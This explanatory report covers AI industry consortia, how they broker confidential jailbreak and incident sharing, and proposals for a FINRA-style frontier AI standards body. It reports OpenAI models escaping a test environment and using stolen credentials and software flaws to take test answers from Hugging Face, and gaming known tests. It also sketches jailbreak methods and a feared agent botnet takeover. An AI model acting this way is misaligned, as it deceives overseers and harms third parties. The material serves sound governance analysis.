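# Neutral brokers, experience exchange and interest representation in AI industry consortia

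## What industry consortia do and why rivals use a broker

An industry consortium is a standing body that several companies, often competitors, set up and fund to do together what none of them will do alone. Airlines and nuclear operators have run such bodies for decades, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) credits them with a key part in making both industries safer. AI consortia are newer. Partnership on AI, the oldest still operating, dates from 2016, and most of the others are less than four years old.

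Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have the most at stake. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they also share dangers. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, and a serious accident at one would bring suspicion on all. To deal with these dangers, they set up the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For membership purposes, the FMF counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The FMF chose this definition to bring in more companies with something to contribute.

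### Consortia, trade associations and self-regulatory organisations

A consortium's founders decide who may join, its members usually pay most of its costs, and it has only the powers over them that they have agreed to. A member that dislikes a decision can leave. The FMF fits this description closely. Membership fees fund it, and a board of representatives from the member companies oversees its executive director.

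A trade association is more open. It typically admits any company in the trade that pays dues, and it exists mainly to represent its members. For instance, BSA | The Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council lobby in Washington for software and technology firms. An association may publish a code of conduct, but it can rarely impose a penalty beyond expulsion.

A self-regulatory organisation sets rules for its industry, checks that its members follow them and can penalise those that don't, usually under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally join FINRA and pay the fees that fund it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. AI has no comparable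 body yet, but Stan (2026) relayed a report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies were planning one modelled on FINRA.

A body's legal form is a poor guide to which of these it is. The FMF is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues, which includes most trade associations, but it does not lobby. Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities, and its members include civil-liberties groups and universities as well as companies. Yet corporate sources supply 53% of its revenue and philanthropy the other 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

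### Brokering, experience exchange and representation

A consortium performs three main functions for its members, and the Open Secure AI Alliance illustrates all of them. The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen founding members to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents (AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf).

The first function is brokering. A broker is a person or organisation that rival companies trust to carry information or proposals between them without taking a side. Nvidia, which founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, was an awkward candidate because it sells its own products. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that on 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The foundation had been a partner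 from the start. Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the foundation described its role as providing a neutral environment in which competing organisations can work on shared infrastructure.

Experience exchange is the regular sharing of incidents, near misses, weaknesses and working methods so that companies can learn from each other. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In August 2026, contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members published a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the scheme, described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), a company would report an AI security incident or near miss in confidence. The exchange would warn any organisation affected, look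 across reports for safeguards that keep failing in the same way, and turn its findings into guidance, tests and detection rules that others could use. The proposal cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent.

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance formed days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers.

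Interest representation means speaking for member companies to governments and the public, including through lobbying. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites new members to help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators. It also argues that open models, which anyone may download and inspect, are foundational to secure AI. This position is part of an ongoing policy dispute, and it suits members such as Hugging Face and Mistral, whose business depends on open models.

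These functions can conflict. An incident exchange depends on members admitting failures, while lobbying works better when members appear to have few. An organisation that did both would hold the best evidence for a stricter rule while having a mandate to argue against it. A broker that advocates publicly can also lose its standing with companies that disagree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep their leading models closed, had not joined the alliance by early August, though its stance on openness may not have been the reason.

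The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) deals with the conflict by staying out of lobbying. But its mandate includes sharing information with governments, and in its early plans it offered to contribute to government initiatives such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Informing a government is hard to separate from influencing it, and a body funded by six of the largest AI developers will have trouble convincing everyone that it only informs.

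### Why competitors do not simply talk to each other

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. An incident report is useful to others only if it is detailed, and the details are what a company least wants a rival to see. A full account of July's escape, for example, would have to explain how the models got out, what the monitoring missed and how OpenAI tests its systems. A competitor could use that account to learn how OpenAI works or to win over OpenAI's customers. A broker can remove the names, combine the report with others and pass on only the lesson.

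Legal risk is another reason companies stay silent. A written admission that a safeguard failed may later become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt a regulator's inquiry, and some conversations between rivals can themselves break competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which prohibits agreements that harm competition. A broker can set rules in advance for what members may discuss and who sees the record, but it cannot eliminate the legal risk. For example, the SAFE draft promises learning without blame but also respect for existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a confidential report would not by itself free a company from a duty to tell a regulator or a customer.

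A broker can also help limit free riding, in which a company benefits from a joint effort without contributing its share. A company that investigates and reports its own failure pays for the work and risks exposure, while the others get the lesson for free. If every company holds back for this reason, few reports arrive. A broker can see who contributes and, if its members give it that power, exclude companies that never do. The FMF's members have gone some way towards this by signing an agreement to share certain safety information with one another.

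These obstacles remain even when rivals share an interest in safety. Public administration scholars Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis observe that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to work together because competition makes them reluctant to share information.

### The forms a broker can take

Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, studied networks, by which they mean three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own. They distinguish three ways of running one:

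- Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves and no separate body stands between them.
- Under a lead organisation, one member coordinates the rest and takes the main decisions.
- Under a network administrative organisation, the members (or a government) create a separate body whose only job is to run the network. It may be a single facilitator or a full office with a director, staff and a board drawn from the members.

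The FMF fits the definition of a network administrative organisation almost exactly. The Open Secure AI Alliance started closer to the lead-organisation form, with Nvidia as the lead, but dropped that form within about five weeks.

In their account, the best form depends on how widely members trust each other, how many there are, how far they agree on goals and how much the joint work requires skills that no single member has. Shared governance suits groups of fewer than about six to eight members who trust each other and want the same thing. It breaks down as a group grows because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of members. Six companies make 15 pairs, which is manageable. The Agentic AI Foundation, with 305 members, would have 46,360 pairs to maintain, or 305 links if every member dealt with a central office.

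The FMF has six members, few enough for shared governance, so thin trust and the need for specialist staff better explain why it has an office than size does. But Provan and Kenis expect a separate administrative body to work well only where trust is at least moderate and agreement on goals is moderately high, because the members must jointly supervise the people they have hired. A broker therefore reduces the trust that rivals need but does not replace it. Where trust is lower, they expect a lead organisation to do better. That option offers little help in AI, because the lead organisation would be one of the competitors, and they warn that this form tends to drift towards the leader's own needs.

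Provan and Kenis drew these propositions from earlier research and their own observation, much of it on health and social services, and did not test them on fierce commercial rivals. A later literature review, *Modes of network governance revisited*, found that the scheme had grown into an established research programme over 15 years. This shows that the scheme is useful, but not that it predicts how AI companies will behave.

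A broker's position matters as well as how its members organise it. In *Structures of Mediation*, Gould and Fernandez (1989) sorted brokers by the groups they belong to. Suppose a message passes from A through a broker, B, to C. If all three belong to the same group, B is a coordinator, such as an AI company that passes one competitor's warning on to another. If A and C belong to one group and B comes from outside it, B is a consultant, which is how the Linux Foundation presents itself. A gatekeeper belongs to C's group and controls what reaches it from outside, as a consortium does when it decides which independent researchers' findings to circulate. A representative belongs to A's group and speaks for it to outsiders, as a trade association does before a legislature. A liaison connects two groups and belongs to neither, as when a non-profit carries a developer's test results to a government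 agency.

Whether the FMF is a consultant or a coordinator depends on how one draws the groups. LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a textbook chapter on the method, cautions that any division of a network, even a random one, will produce apparent brokers. The FMF's staff are not employees of the six companies, which suggests a consultant. But the companies' fees pay for the office and their representatives sit on its board, which suggests a coordinator. Both readings are defensible, and much of the argument about the FMF's neutrality depends on which one people adopt.

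Brokerage is also "a fragile relationship", according to *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011). Among AI companies, it could break down if a broker that knows every member's failures leaked them or favoured the largest payer, or if members that came to know each other through the broker decided to deal directly.

### The AI bodies of late 2026

Two of the seven bodies in the table below changed during 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, and in May NIST, the US government's standards agency, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The new programme gives more weight to innovation and adoption, though it also revives a group on chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July, NIST said work should resume in earnest in August. The consortium is a government-run broker. Each member normally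 signs a research agreement with NIST and may comment publicly on the consortium only through a fixed statement.

The Coalition for Secure AI operates under OASIS Open, a non-profit standards organisation. The coalition has more than 40 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced its 305th member in October, less than a year after its launch. Partnership on AI's latest count, given in its welcome to ten new partners, is more than 140.

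| Body | Founded | Members | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | More than 140 companies, universities, charities and media groups in 17 countries | Guidance on responsible AI |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Companies, universities and research groups | Shared benchmark tests of AI performance and safety |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety practice and information sharing among frontier developers |
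| NIST AI Consortium | 2023 | More than 280 organisations before the 2026 relaunch | Methods for measuring and evaluating AI |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | More than 40 partner organisations | Guidance and tools for securing AI systems |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 2025 | 305 organisations | Open technical standards for AI agents |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | More than 120 organisations in August 2026 | Open tools for cyber defence; proposed incident exchange |

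The same few companies belong to several of these consortia. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were all founding sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition*. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* lists the same five (Amazon through its cloud business) among the top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation. All six FMF companies appear on NIST's list of the government consortium's inaugural members from 2024, and the FMF, Partnership on AI and MLCommons are also listed as members. This overlap helps good practice spread. It also lets a company take an awkward subject to whichever forum will demand the least of it, and none of the seven has FINRA's power to punish a member that does so.

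The main dispute is whether a broker's lack of power to punish members is a defect. Some argue that voluntary exchange through a trusted broker is the right design, because companies will disclose their failures only to a body that cannot punish them. Others argue that exchange is not enough and that the industry needs its own body with the power to judge its members. Critics of both views say that coordination on public safety should not be left to the companies at all.

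The three camps disagree on six questions. Do competitors share important information, or only what they lose nothing by sharing? Does peer pressure work when a regulator or insurer backs it, as in nuclear power and aviation? Does it work without penalties, as the chemical industry and the signatories of AI safety pledges have tried to show? Can a broker be neutral when its members fund it? How much does competition law allow rivals to agree on? And how useful is a joint effort if some of the developers it most needs don't join?

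## The case for voluntary exchange through a trusted broker

The FMF holds that rival AI companies will tell each other about dangerous flaws provided that the subject is narrow, the channel is confidential, and recipients may use what they learn only for safety. It has built an exchange on this belief. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, defended the approach before a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) urged policymakers to strengthen the channels companies already use instead of setting up new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective.

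The argument starts from the commercial and legal fears that keep companies quiet. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) that these fears quickly erode the value of sharing. A limit on use eases the commercial fear by forbidding recipients to exploit a competitor's flaw in the market. Confidentiality makes a disclosure less likely to reach regulators or litigants. A narrow scope gives company lawyers fewer kinds of disclosure to worry about. The FMF stresses that a narrow scope also brings together the teams that build the technical fixes, so that they receive information they can act on.

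Once companies' fears about sharing are small enough, self-interest should lead them to share. A company that discloses a jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards) gives away little that helps it win customers, and in return it learns about jailbreaks its rivals found first.

Some critics of the companies' secrecy agree that fear plays a part. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite legal scholars who warned that the threat of negligence claims can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect the same fear when companies ignore outsiders. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)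 a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two concede that an understaffed inbox would explain this equally well.

Besides fear, competition may also keep companies from sharing what they learn. A company that finds a flaw in its own model can fix it, tell nobody and leave its competitors exposed. If that temptation is strong, companies could share very little through a confidential channel, even one that removed every legal worry.

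### What the members signed

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) made public a voluntary information-sharing agreement that all six of its members had signed. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, FMF staff spent about a year working with the members' technical experts and lawyers to settle what the agreement would cover and which legal protections it needed.

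The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A member might describe who is behind an attack, the route they took or the technical traces they left.
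- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Many familiar complaints about AI, such as biased answers and copyright infringement, fall outside all three. The FMF deliberately kept the scope narrow. It believes that under a vague mandate, participants receive too much material with no clear bearing on their work, and important warnings get lost because nobody is responsible for receiving them.

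Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest category for competitors to discuss, because a warning about a new capability may reveal how advanced an unreleased model is, whereas a jailbreak reveals a weakness in a product that is often already on sale. The FMF reports that members have shared the information the agreement covers, but its examples are all vulnerabilities and defences.

A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, which the May brief sets out:

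| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Create training examples that close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Plan countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker |
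| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Write internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

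By implication, a recipient may not quote a rival's flaw in a sales pitch or use a warning about a rival's new capability to plan its own products. This limit is hard to enforce, because training examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it a better product, and an engineer who knows a competitor's weakness cannot forget it when planning the next release. The FMF has not published how it checks compliance or what happens to members that break the limit.

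The FMF has disclosed equally little about how the exchange works. The brief describes a "legal and technical architecture" that lets members speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with competition law. The public descriptions leave open whether FMF staff read the material, whether they remove the sender's name, and how long anyone keeps it. These details matter to the theory because a broker that removes names gives senders a protection that a secure mailbox does not.

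### One jailbreak, from discovery to fix

Public accounts describe parts of how jailbreaks are shared through the FMF's channel, but none covers a single jailbreak from start to finish. Before the agreement existed, Anthropic's researchers published several jailbreaks, and the FMF helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on how criminals and state-backed groups misuse its models.

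Under the agreement, a company can share a finding with other members without publishing it first. Suppose researchers at one member discover that their model will answer a forbidden question if the user breaks it into a dozen harmless-looking ones. They can send the other members the technique and the prompts that demonstrate it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 confirmed that members had exchanged repositories of jailbreaks, so there is evidence that such sharing happens, though not that any particular jailbreak was shared.

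The steps at the receiving company are inferred. Its staff would presumably try the prompts on their own models. If the prompts succeeded, the staff could add them to the training examples for a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers, then repeat the test and release the fix. The agreement appears to permit all of this. It need not take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The FMF has not described a case in which this happened. It also has not disclosed whether a recipient must tell the sender that the flaw affected its model too, which the sender would need to know to judge whether sharing was worth the effort.

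The route is less certain when an outsider makes the discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that draw out information on CBRN weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether those agreements allow a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company to warn another whose model has the same flaw. The company that received the report could pass it on through the FMF, but no published term obliges it to do so.

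The best-known jailbreak involving two FMF members led to government intervention. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic that week. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was soon in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. An official told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that hours of talks on 12 June had failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its underlying model, and users had lost access by about ten o'clock.

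Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic later restored Fable 5 worldwide. The public record does not appear to show whether Amazon also warned Anthropic through the FMF.

The episode exposes a gap in the design. The nine permitted uses limit what a company may do with information it receives through the channel. As far as the published terms show, they do not limit what it may do with a flaw it finds itself in another member's model. Reporting such a flaw to the government may be the responsible choice when the danger is urgent, but it can also take the other member's leading product off the market. The FMF cannot promise its members that whoever finds the next flaw in their models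 will use its confidential channel.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The FMF thinks people often confuse three activities, and that rules written for one can damage another. Information sharing is a continuous, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society that aims to prevent trouble. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets set criteria, normally because a law or order requires it. Incident response means containing and recovering from an incident as it unfolds. The affected developer leads the response, often with outside lawyers and forensic specialists.

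The escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment in July could have called for response, reporting and sharing. Response would mean stopping the models, cancelling the stolen credentials and helping Hugging Face secure its servers. Reporting would mean notifying an authority wherever a law required it. Sharing would mean telling Anthropic or Google which weakness in the test environment the models had exploited. Sharing would also cover any earlier attempts that OpenAI's monitoring had blocked, which might never meet the threshold for a formal report.

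Those smaller events are at the centre of the FMF's argument about mandatory reporting. The FMF does not oppose such reporting, which it regards as a way for governments to oversee the industry. In slides of the same title as the brief, for a NIST workshop on 14 May, the Frontier Model Forum adds only that it is not involved in it. Its objection is to duties that are too broad. Suppose a law required developers to report every safety-related anomaly within three days. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief predicts several kinds of damage from a rule like this:

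- The authority would receive so many reports that serious ones would be hard to pick out.
- Companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their figures.
- A short deadline would produce reports written before anyone had found the cause.
- If taking part in a sharing forum could itself trigger a duty to report, companies would say less there.

The last point matters most for the FMF's own exchange, but its strength depends on how the law is written. If the incident itself triggers the duty to report, a company must report to the authority whether or not it has told its competitors, so it gains little by withholding the information from them. Companies are more likely to hold back if sharing triggers the duty or leaves a record that a regulator can later demand. The brief gives no example of an AI company that withheld a warning for either reason. It mentions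 that aviation and nuclear energy have faced similar problems but does not show that broad reporting duties stopped anyone there from sharing information.

The FMF also wants the companies that must report to help define what counts as reportable. These companies know the technology best, but they also have an interest in a high reporting threshold, and a legislature that takes the advice will have to account for that interest.

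Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company had volunteered to an agency. Developers will presumably be less candid with an agency if they expect what they say to become public.

In his testimony, Meserole argued that the hacking skills of the newest models, which had alarmed officials that spring, should have surprised nobody. Early in 2025, for example, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. Leading models reached about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%. Meserole concluded that the existing channels between companies and governments need strengthening. The FMF had been publishing on frontier risks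 since 2023, and many developers already had voluntary arrangements with the US government, but by his own account policymakers' awareness of the trend was still relatively low. This weakens the claim that trusted relationships are enough to keep a government informed, though it does not count against the 2025 agreement, which at this stage covers only FMF members.

### Results and plans

The FMF's claims about the exchange have grown stronger over time. In February 2026 it reported that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, and that the exchange had helped it develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. By May it was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In June, Meserole told Congress that the FMF had established the mechanism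 and that all its members were party to it.

None of these statements identifies an improvement or the company that made it. Neither they nor the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which devotes a page to the exchange, appears to give the number of items shared or fixes made. The claims come from the organisation that runs the channel, and they fit frequent and occasional sharing equally well. They do establish that six competitors set up a legal route for discussing their flaws and have used it, which is more than most of the industry has done.

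The FMF ended its May brief by promising further updates over the coming months. Its *Publications* list, archived in September with entries up to 31 July, shows no updates on the exchange except Meserole's testimony.

In November, the FMF released the next visible product of its members' cooperation, a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, an assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily an attacker could discover it.

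These four categories closely match a draft that Anthropic had published when it restored Fable 5, after work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools attackers already have. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but it scores zero today because any scanner detects it.

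A common scale would help the exchange, because a company that receives fifty jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. It might also have given Anthropic and the White House a shared way to argue about Amazon's discovery. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors give similar ratings and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It is uncertain how much credit the 2025 agreement deserves, since the Fable 5 dispute gave the companies a strong, separate reason to agree on a scale.

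The FMF also plans to open the exchange to non-member companies. In February it announced a pilot that would start with other frontier developers, and in May it said it was working on the expansion and exploring exchanges with governments. It wants to use the same infrastructure to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It does not appear to have named any outside company that has joined. Each new company would spread warnings further, but existing members would have to trust it with their unpatched flaws, and the case for the exchange depends on their willingness to do that.

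### Judging a confidential exchange from outside

One objection is that nobody outside the six companies can tell whether any of this works. The FMF has not published the text of the agreement, so readers cannot check how much discretion members keep, whether the agreement has any means of enforcement, or whether a member could sign it and share nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defends confidentiality on the grounds that the findings are themselves dangerous. Attackers can use a working jailbreak if it is published before every affected company has fixed it. The FMF's *AI-Cyber Workstream* applies the same reasoning to its publications on cyber threats, which experts review before release. For biological risks, the FMF has proposed three tiers of disclosure: some test results would be public, some would be shared only with trusted experts, and some would stay within the company.

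The policy is visible in research funded by the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme that the FMF now manages. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research, and made them available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. In December 2025 the FMF was still withholding those prompts for a review of the hazards.

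This is a good reason to keep the contents of the exchange secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the agreement's terms or simple totals. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of jailbreaks members shared last year or how long a typical fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use the FMF's channel heavily and to say publicly how much they use it.

The FMF could fairly answer that, with only six members, even an anonymous total might let insiders guess who had reported what. Totals can also mislead, because a falling count could mean fewer flaws or less candour, and a company that wanted to look cooperative could pad its total with trivial findings. Meserole told Congress that channels should favour "signal rather than volume", and publishing raw counts would encourage volume. Severity ratings would partly solve this, because the FMF could publish how many serious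 jailbreaks members had exchanged and how many they had fixed. An independent auditor could also inspect the records in confidence and report only whether every member contributes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further, with a clearinghouse that takes reports from anyone. It would grade each jailbreak, warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and allow limited time for repairs. It would then help the finder publish, and would release figures on how quickly each model's developer had responded. Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has brokered the disclosure of software flaws among competing vendors since 1988. This is still voluntary exchange through a trusted broker, and the companies would still pay the bounties. But the secrecy would be temporary, and no company could suppress a report by declining to pass it on.

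## The case for an industry body that can judge its members

A developer could join every kind of exchange described so far, learn of each jailbreak as soon as a rival found it, and still release a model that its own staff thought unsafe. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, more information from competitors would not have helped, because the executives had already been warned and nobody could overrule them.

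Some of the industry's leaders therefore want a body that does more than exchange experience. It would set common standards, check whether each company meets them and decide who is qualified to do the checking. The best-known advocates are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Their companies all belong to the FMF, so they presumably want such a body alongside the exchange.

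The case for such a body rests on the race between developers. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a less careful rival. A common standard would impose the delay on all of them. But no company will accept that for long unless it can be sure the others are waiting too, so someone has to check compliance.

### What the company leaders proposed

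In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called for the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. He argued that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that commercial and geopolitical competition leaves too little time to catch up. He proposed modelling the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Industry would mostly fund it, because skilled testers and computing power are expensive. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

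The body would pick a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and update them regularly. Any company whose model exceeded the thresholds on these benchmarks would count as a "Frontier Lab", wherever it was based and whether its models were open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. A Frontier Lab would share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was at stake.

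At first the labs would help design the tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop enough expertise to write its own tests, which developers would not see in advance. A company that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them without making it safer.

The review would also be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

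The voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan is weaker than it appears because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over its model a few days before launch. Failing the test would begin to matter in the later phase, which depends on government action because a private body cannot bar a product from the American market.

The idea quickly won support outside Google. Fortune (2026) reported endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

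In July, Amodei wanted a stronger authority, a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set out a broader plan, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast explains why he did not want to wait for a regulator.

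The essay sets out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
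- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step fills a gap in Hassabis's proposal, which concentrates on models nearing release. A reviewer who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company cut corners in training or how the company uses more powerful models internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review tied to a release date might have come too late. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

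OpenAI mainly confirmed that the companies were already working together. On 15 September it said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to develop a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Altman told a conference that day that the industry should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". He called accidents unavoidable and wanted a culture of reporting them openly. The talks predated Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Stan recounts that Altman addressed the UN Security Council a week after OpenAI's announcement. He said his company would slow its pace, and he asked for standards both within countries and between them.

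### How FINRA judges its members

According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit, but its authority comes from federal law.

Congress first allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938, when it amended the Securities Exchange Act. Firms could stay out, but the law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. The brokers' association became FINRA in 2007, when it absorbed the member-regulation arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Hassabis hopes that AI can go from voluntary to compulsory review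 quickly, but brokerage took 45 years to go from voluntary to compulsory membership.

FINRA must file its proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can reject them. FINRA's examiners visit member firms periodically, and the riskiest firms most often. They inspect records, question staff and refer serious problems to an enforcement department. A firm that disputes the charges can have a hearing, then appeal within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

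In 2023 FINRA oversaw about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 registered individuals. Its fines usually total tens of millions of dollars a year. In June 2021 it imposed its largest penalty up to that time, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. FINRA found, among other things, that Robinhood had given customers misleading information, failed to supervise the app's technology before outages in March 2020, and carelessly approved customers for options trading.

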